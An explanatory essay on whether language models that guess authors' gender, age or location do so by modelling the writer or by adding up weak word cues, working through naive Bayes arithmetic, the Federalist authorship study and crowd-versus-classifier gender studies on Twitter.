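# Do language models that infer hidden facts about authors model minds, or add up weak word cues?

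## Two explanations of how a model guesses who wrote a text

Attribute inference means guessing a fact about an author, such as gender, age, personality, location or income, from text that does not state it. People do it whenever they read strangers. Take this invented comment from an online forum:

> Third night shift in a row and the lift's out again, so I did the stairs with two coffees and my knees complaining the whole way. Haha, love this job really.

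A reader might guess that the writer is British ("lift"), over forty (the knees), a hospital or care worker on a modest wage, and a woman. The reader might also guess that the writer is tired, that the second coffee is for a colleague, and that "love this job" is partly a joke. Some of these guesses rely on stereotypes, and any of them could be wrong.

Since the 2000s, researchers have written programs that make such guesses, mostly under the name "author profiling". Some very simple programs that only register which words occur did better than human readers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make these guesses on request. They may be doing the same arithmetic on words at a larger scale, or building some internal picture of the writer.

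### The basic terms

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, formalised the task for language models. The model receives a text *t* by an author *u* inside a fixed prompt and returns a list of attribute-value pairs, such as (location, Melbourne). A pair is correct if it matches the truth about *u*. In their best-known example, a commuter complains of being stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne because drivers make hook turns there. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses the same set-up and treats it as an attack on privacy, in which the attacker varies the prompt without changing the model to get as many values right as possible across all users and attributes.

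A cue is any feature of a text that is statistically associated with an attribute. "Hook turn" is a very strong cue to location. Most cues are far weaker, like the "haha" in the comment above.

A word-count classifier uses only cues. It records which words or short character strings occur in a text, ignores their order (a "bag of words"), and adds up one learned weight for each. It would reduce the night-shift comment to an unordered list that includes "knees", "love", "haha" and "lift". That list doesn't show whose knees they are or whether the love is sincere, because both depend on how the words relate to one another.

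Such a classifier is supervised, meaning that it learns its weights from texts labelled with the right answer. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011) trained theirs on about 147,000 Twitter users whose gender they had taken from linked blog profiles. A language model can instead work zero-shot, meaning that it gets the text and the question but no labelled examples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) even used such a prompt to ask for the writer's name. Some studies are nearly zero-shot, such as *Language Models Model Us* (2024), an experiment on dating-site essays that put a few sample answers into each prompt, mostly to get one-word replies.

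The human baseline is the accuracy of human readers on the same task, either one reader's or that of a pooled vote. Burger and colleagues could measure both because they collected five judgements for each Twitter user, from a total of 794 crowd workers. Staab and colleagues had no independent human baseline. They used their own annotations of Reddit profiles as the answer key, and the annotators could see the forum names and use a search engine for hard cases, while the models received only the comments. A test that scores models by their agreement with human labels cannot show that they are more accurate than humans overall, though a model may well have guessed better than a person on a particular profile.

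### The argument from next-word prediction

The author-modelling reading holds that a language model's guesses come from a structured internal model of the author. The main argument for it starts from how these systems learn. During training a language model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. What comes next depends partly on who is writing. After the comment about the stairs, a sentence about the ward sister is likelier if a nurse wrote it than if a security guard did. Summing over the possible kinds of author gives

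p(next token | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next token | author, text)

and the first factor on the right is attribute inference. Nobody asks the model who the author is, yet a better guess lowers its prediction error. The equation describes the distribution that the model has to match, though, and a network might come close to the right probabilities without any separate part that stands for the author.

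Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy case in which such a part does appear. The case is an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent neural network to predict the text, without author labels. A linear classifier then identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. The state also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

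If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and authors draw from them at random, 98% is about the highest accuracy possible. One O-type article in sixteen will open with five propositions from the same set, and at that point it looks just like an A-type or B-type article. So the network had extracted nearly all the information the text contained about its author, though it was trained only to predict the next token. But the order of propositions carries no information in this world, so a simple tally of A's and B's would have done equally well. The experiment shows that prediction can produce a usable representation of the author, but it doesn't show that this requires more than counting.

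Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the pressure to identify the author of real text does not stop at the level of human ability, because a predictor has to match whatever the writer happened to write. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write an entry by picking two primes and multiplying them, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is much harder.

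Yudkowsky thinks that people present the same asymmetry. A person can make a mistake without effort, but an observer has to know that person well to predict it. He imagines someone inventing the nonsense words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind that has perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. That mind could play the speaker as an actress plays a part, and this wouldn't show that it was only as clever as the speaker. In his view, working out who is talking in that much detail takes harder thinking than talking does. He also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Yudkowsky did not claim that the models of 2023 could predict anywhere near as well as the mind he imagined. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors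 Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, restates his central point that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so the ability of human writers doesn't limit how capable a model that predicts their text can become.

Readers who replied to Yudkowsky's essay mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Several disputed his claim that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", because the difficulty depends on whether a model must predict text tolerably or almost perfectly. One reply conceded that the lowest error a task allows is a poor guide to the error a given system will reach. Another added that developers now also train models in other ways, so the question of what a pure text predictor could become is largely academic. These objections don't remove the incentive to improve,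 but they do mean that the incentive alone doesn't show how much a particular model has learned about writers.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared how well people and models predict the next word in ordinary web text. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both in how often their top guess was right and in how much probability they gave to the words that came. The next word depends on much besides the author, so this result doesn't show that models have superhuman knowledge of authors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than a person does.

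The strongest version of the author-modelling explanation says that a good enough predictor may need to know more about writers than human readers do. On this view, training rewards a model for recovering whatever produced the text, including the writer's age, schooling, beliefs and purposes. It keeps rewarding improvement beyond human skill, using the writing of more people than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model then draws on what it has learned when asked directly about an author. *Language Models Model Us* comes close to this view. It describes the goal of pretraining as understanding authors well enough to predict their text, and suggests measuring a model's understanding of a user by how well it predicts the user's words. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of such guesses, is more careful. It says that models "plausibly" have strong expectations about who writes what, because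 these help prediction, and that later stages of training may stop models from stating them.

### The cue-aggregation reading and the deflationary argument

The cue-aggregation explanation is much simpler. On this view, a language model guesses facts about an author by adding up many weak statistical cues, as a word-count classifier does. "Lift" makes a British author more likely, "knees" a middle-aged one, and "haha" and "love" a woman. The model has learned a vast number of such associations from its training text, and it doesn't need to picture a particular person on the stairs. It may use more cues than a word-count classifier, and finer ones, but it does the same kind of thing with them.

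Privacy researchers sometimes describe language models as adding up weak cues. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), for example, says that they "can aggregate weak signals distributed across a text". But the paper says this to explain its choice of privacy test, not to report a finding about what happens inside a model.

What gives the reading its force is the record of the older classifiers. Burger and colleagues gave theirs nothing but the presence or absence of words and character strings, and reported that it outperformed "almost all humans on the same task". From results like this one can build a short argument against taking a language model's success as a sign of insight into people:

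1. Word-count classifiers beat human readers at attribute inference.
2. Word-count classifiers do not model minds.
3. So beating human readers at attribute inference is no sign of modelling minds.

On this deflationary argument, beating human readers is no evidence that a language model has a model of the author, though it may still have one.

### Accuracy, structure and minds

The argument starts from accuracy and draws a conclusion about minds, and people discussing language models often reason in the opposite direction. They tend to conflate three claims, though one could be true of a model without the others.

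To show that a model is more accurate than humans, a researcher has to test both on the same texts and score them against a reliable answer key. The scores don't show how the model reaches its answers, because a lookup table with the right entries would score just as well.

The claim that a language model uses a structured model of the author is about how it gets from the text to its answer. In a structured model, the inferred traits are linked to one another and affect what the system does next. If the system infers that a nurse wrote the night-shift comment, it should adjust its guess about the writer's income and assign a higher probability to a mention of patients in the next sentence. If an experimenter directly changed the represented occupation, those predictions should change too. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the agent behind a text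 and, separately, that these representations cause the models' predictions. A system could form and use such representations and still guess less accurately than an attentive human reader.

The claim that a model represents the author's mind means that it represents the author's beliefs, aims and feelings, and not only demographic facts. A system might correctly infer that our writer is a 45-year-old nurse in Leeds, and keep all these details consistent with each other, without representing whether she likes her job. Personality scores are a borderline case, because they describe a psychological disposition but no particular belief or aim.

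Andreas does mean minds, in a limited sense, since his claims are about beliefs, desires and intentions. One of his cases is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy. By fixing the unit's value, the experimenters could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The unit therefore represented an attitude of the author, and the network used it in writing. But this is only one attitude on one scale, and Andreas calls such findings "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

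*Language Models Model Us* has a title that suggests minds, but it tests how well models guess gender, sexual orientation, education, ethnicity and age. Its authors say they chose these because they could find data on them, while the traits they cared about more, such as personality, trust and belief, are harder to measure. Their headline result, that GPT-3.5 guessed gender correctly for 86% of essay writers, is about a demographic fact. No human readers judged the same essays, so the result does not show that the model guesses gender better than people do.

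## How weak word cues add up to an accurate guess

The deflationary argument rests on the success of word-count classifiers, whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From a text to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (2026) works through a small example with film reviews. A naive Bayes classifier learns from three negative reviews, such as "just plain boring", and two positive ones. It then has to label a new review, "predictable with no fun". The same steps would apply if the labels were "woman" and "man".

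The classifier first counts the words in the reviews, finding 14 in the negative ones and nine in the positive ones. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once, only in the negative reviews, and "fun" occurs once, only in the positive reviews. "With" occurs in none of the five reviews, so the classifier drops it from the new review.

It then turns the counts into weights. First it adds one to every count, because a word that never occurred in one class would otherwise have a probability of zero there and outweigh all the other evidence. For each word, it estimates the probability in negative reviews, divides it by the probability in positive ones, and takes the logarithm. "Predictable" has a probability of 2/34 in negative reviews and 1/29 in positive ones, so its weight is 0.53 in favour of "negative". "No" has the same weight, and "fun" has a weight of −0.85, which favours "positive".

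The score is the sum of these weights and a starting value, which is 0.41 because three of the five training reviews were negative. Here the score is 0.41 + 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.85 = 0.62. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts this into a 65% probability that the review is negative.

This method is naive Bayes. For two classes A and B, it computes

log [P(A | text) / P(B | text)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ n(w) × log [P(w | A) / P(w | B)]

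where n(w) is the number of times that word w occurs in the text. Each logarithm inside the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the word is in texts of class A than in texts of class B. The formula assumes that the position of a word doesn't matter and that, within a class, words occur independently of one another. The independence assumption is plainly false. People who write "night" are likelier than others to write "shift" as well, and naive Bayes then counts one fact about the writer twice.

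Logistic regression adds up weights and converts the sum to a probability in the same way, but it adjusts all the weights together to give the true labels of the training texts as much probability as possible. Correlated features therefore don't "double count" (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). For example, "night" and "shift" can share the weight that naive Bayes would give to each. The method doesn't need words to be independent, but it does assume that each further occurrence of a word changes the log odds by the same amount, whatever other words the text contains.

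Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the 10,000 most frequent words and symbols in the posts of 14,464 American Twitter users. They had inferred the users' gender from first names. A model with thousands of adjustable weights can fit accidents in its training texts. In their example, men happen to use a word like "John" three times and women never use it, so the model could become almost certain that anyone who uses the word is a man. To prevent such overfitting, they used regularization, which dampens the effect of any single word. The classifier got the gender right for 88.0% of users it had not seen in training.

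### Adding up cues that are right 55% of the time

Suppose that a classifier adds up cues of equal weight, each of which points to the right one of two answers 55% of the time, and goes with the majority. If the cues are independent, it would be right about 69% of the time with 25 cues, about 84% with 101, and about 98% with 401.

Accuracy rises because the expected number of correct cues exceeds half by an amount that grows in proportion to n, the number of cues, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n. The ratio of the two is

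z = 0.05n / √(0.55 × 0.45 × n) ≈ 0.10√n

and the accuracy is approximately the share of a normal curve that lies below z.

This calculation assumes that the cues' errors are independent, but in real texts they are correlated. A man who blogs about planning his wedding may use dozens of words that appeared mostly in women's writing in the classifier's training data, and they will all push its guess in the same wrong direction. If the errors of every pair of cues have a correlation of ρ, the scatter grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and z can't rise above about 0.10/√ρ. However many cues there are, the classifier does no better than it would with 1/ρ independent ones, which is 100 for a correlation of 0.01 and 20 for a correlation of 0.05.

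| Number of cues | Accuracy if independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 67% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 401 | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% | 67% |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two words would be very hard to detect, yet it lowers the accuracy of the classifier with 401 cues by about 16 percentage points. The same mathematics applies to juries that decide by majority vote, where the result for independent voters is called Condorcet's jury theorem. *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* proves that, under one model of how votes depend on each other, positive correlation makes a jury less accurate. Adding jurors can then reduce accuracy until the jury passes a certain size.

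Real classifiers can do better than the ceilings in the table. Some of their cues are much stronger than 55%, and a method that learns unequal weights can favour cues whose errors fall in different texts.

### The disputed Federalist papers

Statisticians first used such a sum on a large scale to tell two authors apart. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published the *Federalist* essays, which urged New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Some later lists credited Hamilton with twelve essays that others credited to Madison. Style was little help in deciding between them, because both men wrote in the same oratorical manner. In a 1941 count, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

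Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, relied mostly on function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which an author uses at a fairly steady rate on any topic. They distrusted words like "war", whose frequency depends on what an essay is about. They used some 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison to estimate each man's rate for each candidate word. Their best single cue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

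To weigh a word, they compared how probable its count was under each man's rate. Suppose that counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. A word that Hamilton uses h times and Madison m times per thousand words, and that occurs x times in a paper of t thousand words, then adds

x × log(h/m) − t × (h − m)

to the log odds that Hamilton wrote the paper. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with "also", at simplified rates of 0.25 for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Four occurrences in 2,000 words favour Madison by about ten to one. Because of the second term, a missing word counts too. On this model, a 2,000-word paper without a single "upon" would favour Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

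They had chosen many of the words because the two men's observed rates differed, so they expected the true rates to be closer together. They therefore adjusted the rates for "also" from 0.28 and 0.70 to 0.31 and 0.67. With the adjusted rates, four occurrences of "also" favor the man who used it more by about 11 to 1, down from about 18 to 1. Regularization has a similar effect in logistic regression.

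The final sum used 30 words. Its main version correctly attributed all 98 papers of known authorship and gave all twelve disputed papers to Madison. The weakest result was for No. 55, where Mosteller and Wallace put the odds at 80 to 1 after several corrections. The 98 known papers had also supplied the word rates, so they were not an independent test. For a simpler score with 20 words, Mosteller and Wallace set the weights on half of the known papers and tested them on the other half, where every Hamilton paper scored higher than every Madison paper. But the gap between the two men's average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second, and the words most tied to a topic lost most of their power to tell the two apart.

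They were surprised that the most common words did best. Eight of these ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together provided more evidence than "upon". They explained that most of the strength of the result came from "fairly modest contributions from many variables", and estimated that treating the words as independent exaggerated the evidence by only about 9%. They also considered possibilities outside the model, such as Madison heavily revising Hamilton's drafts, and thought that odds of even thousands to one might be a bit extreme.

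Later statistical studies have also favoured Madison. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) compared features based on function-word counts with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models such as GPT and LLaMA produce from a text. The function-word features separated the two men's known papers more cleanly and again pointed to Madison. The study fed ready-made embeddings into a separate classifier, so it doesn't measure how well a language model can guess the author when asked.

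### From two men to two genders

An author's gender is harder to guess than which of two known men wrote an essay, because one person's habits are more consistent than a large group's. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, tested a gender classifier on 566 British books and articles averaging about 34,000 words. They balanced the numbers of male and female authors within each genre so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a text's genre.

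Koppel and colleagues' program went through the training documents repeatedly. Whenever it misclassified one, it adjusted the weights of the features, especially those prominent in that document. Using the frequencies of 405 function words, it correctly identified the author's gender in 73.7% of new documents. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when they added parts of speech, singly and in runs of two or three, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. These runs preserve some word order, so only the 73.7% result comes from a classifier that purely counts words.

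With all the features, separate classifiers for fiction and non-fiction were 79.5% and 82.6% accurate. Naive Bayes was only 64.4% and 60.9% accurate, which Koppel and colleagues attribute to the fact that it ignores dependencies between features. In non-fiction, for example, women used "for" and "with" more often than men did, but the sexes differed little in their use of prepositions as a whole. A method that sets its weights jointly can use that contrast.

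Most of the accuracy came from a few features. With only eight features pointing each way, accuracy was still 76.8% for fiction and 79.1% for non-fiction, so the other thousand or so added about three percentage points. We would expect such a small gain if most of the extra cues are very weak or largely duplicate the others.

Some of the cues probably reflect subject matter more than style. In fiction, women used "she" 139 times per 10,000 words and men 67 times, perhaps because women wrote more about female characters. Mosteller and Wallace had warned that pronouns depend dangerously on context. Koppel and colleagues did not test human readers on these documents, so the method's accuracy can't be compared with theirs.

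### Why longer texts help, and why the gain runs out

A longer text contains more cues and gives a better estimate of how often the author uses each word. If someone uses a word once per thousand words, it will usually be missing from a 200-word post. In 20,000 words it should occur about 20 times, enough to distinguish this author from most people who use it half as often.

If authors used words at constant rates, accuracy would keep improving with length. But Mosteller and Wallace found that some words bunch. Hamilton's use of "his", for example, varied far more from passage to passage than a constant rate would allow. They modelled this with a negative binomial distribution, which lets an author's rate vary from one piece of writing to the next. A word with an expected count of λ then has a variance of λ(1 + λ/κ), where a small κ means strong bunching. As a share of the expected count,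 the typical error is

√(1/λ + 1/κ)

and only the 1/λ part shrinks as the text gets longer. If κ is 4, the typical error is 71% when the expected count is four and 51% when it is 100, and it never falls below 50%. More pages of the same essay can't reveal how much the author's usage changes between essays.

A classifier becomes overconfident if it ignores how much an author's use of a word varies from paper to paper. In one of Madison's papers the word "according" is unusually frequent, and under the Poisson model that word alone favoured him as the author by about 14,000 to 1. The negative binomial model, which allows for this variation, reduced the odds to about 12 to 1.

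Guesses about gender and other group attributes have a further limit, because a person may not write like most members of their group. Bamman and colleagues had more than 600 tweets per user on average, and their classifier still got about one user in eight wrong. The people it misclassified had fewer social connections of their own gender, so too little text doesn't fully explain the errors. More text from such a person may only make the classifier more certain of the wrong answer. Koppel and colleagues used documents more than ten times as long as a typical *Federalist* paper and still misclassified about one in five.

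### Why readers are badly placed to do this sum

*Logistic Regression* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) compares texts to detective stories, which are full of clues that readers find hard to weigh. Many of the clues that help a classifier are also hard to notice. In the fiction that Koppel and colleagues studied, women used "for" about 61 times per 10,000 words and men about 56 times, a difference of about half an occurrence in a 1,000-word story. No reader would notice this difference, and using it would also require knowing the normal rate for each gender.

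Function words are easy to overlook because readers usually look for meaning. These words have little meaning by themselves and mainly define relationships between other words (Gill and Swartz, 2011). The absence of a word such as "upon" is even easier to miss.

The vivid cues that readers notice can be good ones. The historian Douglass Adair found that "while" and "whilst" distinguished Hamilton from Madison quite well, and suggested that Mosteller and Wallace look into it. But distinctive words are often rare. Paper No. 55 has few of them, which is partly why the evidence about who wrote it was so weak.

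Even with the right list of words, a person would have to count them. Mosteller and Wallace had a computer for their calculations but no electronic copy of the essays. According to *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (Cook, 2025), they cut a printed copy into individual words and counted those, and Mosteller later admitted he had underestimated how hard this would be.

The reader would then have to remember hundreds of small positive and negative weights and add them up without letting one striking detail decide the guess. In the night-shift comment, a reader can easily judge the writer's age from the remark about sore knees before considering "haha". People also seldom learn whether their guesses about strangers were right, whereas a classifier fits its weights to thousands of correct answers. These are good reasons to expect readers to do worse, but they don't show how much worse.

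### What the sum leaves out

The word-count classifier in the film example ignores word order, so it counted "fun" as praise even though the reviewer wrote "no fun". It still reached the right answer because "predictable" and the larger number of negative training reviews outweighed the mistake. With a starting value of zero, it would have classified the words "no fun" alone as positive. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common repair, which attaches a marker to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that the "like" in "didn't like" becomes a separate word with its own weight. This helps with negation but not with other effects of word order.

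The classifier also can't use extra words to determine whose knees a text mentions. The word "patient's" may add some weight of its own, but that weight is the same whether or not the knees belong to a patient, so it can't cancel the weight for "knees" only when they do.

The classifier learns its weights entirely from the labelled training texts. "Hook turn" would help it place an author in Melbourne only if enough authors labelled as living there had used the phrase. It could not learn the connection from a book on Australian traffic rules. The weights may also fail on a different kind of text. When Koppel and colleagues trained their classifier on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or vice versa, it did barely better than chance.

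## Gender and age: classifiers against human readers

The deflationary argument assumes that word-count classifiers beat human readers at inferring authors' attributes. Testing this requires giving both the same authors, and three studies did so for the gender of Twitter users. The classifier clearly beat the typical single reader in two studies and roughly tied with that reader in the third. Only one study found that the classifier also beat the readers' pooled vote, and its readers were the least accurate of the three groups.

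### Tweets from 18,380 users

Burger and colleagues took their gender labels from blog profiles. To check them, they read the Twitter self-descriptions of 1,000 users and found 150 that revealed the user's gender, such as "mother to 3 boys". For 136 of these users, the blog profile also stated a gender, and it matched the Twitter description every time.

Burger and colleagues compared people with the classifier on 18,380 users who were not in the training data and who had posted 22 tweets on average. Always answering "female" would have been right for 54.9% of these users. The classifier scored 75.5% from the tweets alone. They had used the same users to tune its settings, but it scored almost as well (74.5%) on another group held back until the end. Its features included pairs of adjacent words, but an early version that used only single words still reached 74.0%.

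Even the best cues were weak. "Love" was among the most informative words in the collection, yet only about 68% of the people who used it were women. Women were 55% of all users, so seeing "love" multiplies the odds that the author is a woman by about 1.7. The typed heart "<3" was much stronger, at 86%, but fewer people used it. Only five of the thousand most informative features pointed to male authors. One was the string "Googl", and about 32% of its users were women.

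Burger and colleagues also reported 92% accuracy for a classifier that used each account's screen name, self-description and full name as well as its tweets. People sometimes quote this figure as if it came from just the tweets. The full name alone gave 89.1%, which is unsurprising because many users' first names indicate their gender. The human readers didn't see the names or self-descriptions, so only the 75.5% from tweets can be compared with their results.

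To test human readers, Burger and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each Twitter user, five workers read all the collected tweets and chose "male" or "female". Of the 91,900 answers, 60.4% were correct. Accuracy averaged across workers was higher, at 68.7%, because some of the people who answered most often were also among the least accurate. A majority vote of the five workers was right for 65.7% of users. Giving more weight to workers estimated to be more reliable raised this to 67.3%.

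Fewer than 5% of the 130 workers who judged at least 100 users were more accurate than the classifier. A few of these workers might have received easy users, so Burger and colleagues also scored the classifier on the users each worker had judged. With few exceptions, the classifier did as well as the worker or better.

This is the strongest evidence for the premise, but the human side of the experiment had two weaknesses. Burger and colleagues don't mention any test questions to catch workers who clicked at random, and they acknowledge that poor work is a persistent problem on such sites. The second weakness, which may have mattered more, was language. About a third of the users in the training data tweeted mainly in a language other than English, most often Portuguese or Spanish. The workers gave 91,900 answers, exactly five for each of the 18,380 users, so they must have judged the foreign-language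 accounts too. Many of them probably couldn't read Portuguese, whereas the classifier had been trained on data from thousands of Portuguese speakers.

The ten-point gap between the vote and the classifier could come largely from languages that the readers didn't know. Suppose that a third of the users wrote in languages other than English and that the vote was right for only half of them. To reach 65.7% overall, it must then have been right for about 74% of the English-speaking users, almost as high as the classifier's score for all languages together. This doesn't show that people did as well as the classifier on English speakers, because nobody knows the classifier's score for that group alone.

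### A guessing game with Dutch tweets

In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) used an online game to recruit readers who wanted to do well. Their website guessed people's gender and age from their tweets, and visitors were invited to try to beat it. Players read 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed the writer's gender and age. After each guess, the game showed the right answer, the computer's guess and the average guess of other players. It collected nearly 42,000 usable guesses over about three months in 2013, or about 210 per Twitter user.

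The researchers had hired annotators to determine each user's sex and age from the full Twitter profile and sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. For the game, the researchers replaced names in the tweets with similar ones and removed links. The classifier was a logistic regression on single words.

Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, and the classifier was right for 69% of the users. With 200 users, the difference is four people, too few to show that either was better. The majority vote of all players was right for 84% of the users.

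The players did not improve with practice, even though they learned the right answer after every guess. This is weak evidence against the idea that people guess badly only because they rarely find out whether they were right. The average session lasted fewer than three guesses and the longest had 18, whereas the classifier had learned from many more labelled users.

For 21 of the 200 users (10.5%), both the majority vote and the classifier gave the wrong answer. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect about ten such cases. The published counts also show that the vote and the classifier disagreed on 52 users, and the vote was right for 41 of them.

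Of the 181 players who judged one 16-year-old boy, 77% thought he was a girl. He put hearts in his tweets and wrote things like "lalaloveya". His account showed that he talked mostly with female friends, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he may have picked up their style. They argue that gender in language is partly something people do, and that between 10.5% and 16% of the users didn't write the way the crowd expected of their sex.

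On age, the classifier did slightly worse than individual players. It used linear regression, which adds up word weights to estimate age, and was off by 6.1 years on average, compared with 5.8 for individual players and 4.8 for the average of all the guesses for a user. More than half of the 200 users were under 20, and everyone found older people's ages harder to guess. The crowd's guesses were too low for users from their late twenties upwards, and the error grew with age. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found people between about 30 and 55 use the most standard language because they face pressure to conform at work. A 35-year-old and a 50-year-old may therefore write much alike.

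### Paid raters with quality checks

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, studied the users Burger and colleagues had collected and again hired workers on Mechanical Turk. This time all the tweets were in English and all the workers were in the United States. Workers earned two cents per rating plus small bonuses. About one task in ten was a test in which the answer was explicit in the tweets. The researchers banned the 28 people who failed twice and threw out all their work.

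Nine raters judged each of 2,607 users. Individual ratings were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote was right for 85.8% of users. The classifier, a linear model of single-word frequencies trained on 11,196 other users, was right for 82.9%, about seven percentage points above individual ratings and three below the majority vote.

The comparison with a single rater was not quite fair, because each rater saw 20 tweets and the classifier used 100. Some of the classifier's lead must come from the extra text. A rater who read all 100 tweets would probably do better than 75.7%, though nobody tested this. The raters were paid two cents, and few people would read 100 tweets carefully for that amount.

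The crowd more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men. When Flekova and colleagues combined the classifier's answer with the share of raters who had said "female", accuracy rose to 87.7%, so the word counts contained some information that the nine raters had missed. But the crowd and the classifier disagreed about only 13.6% of users, which implies that both were wrong about roughly 9%, a share similar to that for the Dutch tweets. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about fewer than 3%.

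Flekova and colleagues concluded that people rely on accurate stereotypes but exaggerate them. Men did tweet more about sport and politics, and women more about shopping, housework and beauty, but the raters' guesses correlated more strongly with these topics than the users' actual gender did. This alone doesn't prove exaggeration, because the same would be true of a rater who gave a word like "football" the right weight. That rater's guesses would depend only on the text, while gender is only loosely related to it. The difference in the direction of the errors is better evidence that people and the classifier weighed the cues differently.

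In the same project, nine raters guessed the age of each of 826 users. Individual guesses missed by 7.3 years on average, and the mean of nine guesses missed by 6.1. Guessing the group's average age for everyone would have missed by 8.6 years, so a single rater did little better than someone who knew nothing about the user. There were too few labelled users to train a classifier for comparison. Of these studies, only the Dutch game tested people against a classifier on age, and there the classifier did slightly worse than a single player.

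### One reader or a pooled vote

| Study | Tweets per user | Users in the training data | Single reader | Majority vote | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | 22 on average | 146,925 | 60.4% of answers; 68.7% for the average worker | 65.7% (5 votes) | 75.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 to 40 | Part of a set of just over 3,000 | 71% | 84% (about 210 votes) | 69% |
| Flekova and colleagues | 20 for readers, 100 for the classifier | 11,196 | 75.7% | 85.8% (9 votes) | 82.9% |

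Whether a classifier beats humans can depend entirely on which human score it is compared with. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, the same classifier does much better than a single rater but worse than the raters' majority vote. The single-rater score is the right one for a claim about how well a person can read a stranger, since the majority vote is not any one person's judgement. The vote is a better measure of how much readers can collectively get out of the text, so a classifier that loses to it has missed information that people could find.

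Adding votes helps less when most readers make the same mistake, for example about a boy who writes like his female friends. If nine raters were each right 75.7% of the time for every user and made their errors independently, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. The real figure was 85.8%. In the Dutch game, the majority of 210 independent players, each right 71% of the time, would almost never be wrong, but the real majority was wrong for 16% of users. The readers' errors were correlated, as the errors of a classifier's cues are. This also explains why Flekova and colleagues saw a large gain from one vote to three, a smaller gain from three to five, and hardly any after that.

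### Text, training data and incentives

The classifiers differed in accuracy partly because they had different amounts of data. In the experiment by Burger and colleagues, accuracy rose from 67.8% with a single tweet to 75.5% with all of a user's tweets. Their classifier beat the Dutch one by more than six percentage points with about as many tweets per user, probably because it was trained on roughly fifty times as many people, though the languages and features also differed. Its accuracy was still rising when they ran out of training users. The classifier of Flekova and colleagues had far fewer training users but four or five times as much text per person, and it was the most accurate of the three.

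The human scores varied even more, although readers saw similar amounts of text. Both American teams used Mechanical Turk and drew on the same pool of Twitter users, but the share of correct individual answers rose from 60.4% in the earlier study to 75.7% in the later one. The later study only included English speakers who had tweeted at least 100 times in half a year, and they may have been easier to judge. But test questions and a common language probably account for much of the difference. A single rater in the later study was about as accurate as the earlier study's classifier, so the claim that this classifier outperformed almost all humans would have been much harder to defend against such raters.

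The readers' own backgrounds seem to matter less. *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts* (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues) reports an earlier experiment with 1,000 users by some of the same researchers. Women guessed gender correctly 75% of the time and men 73%. On age, raters in their thirties were the most accurate and the least confident.

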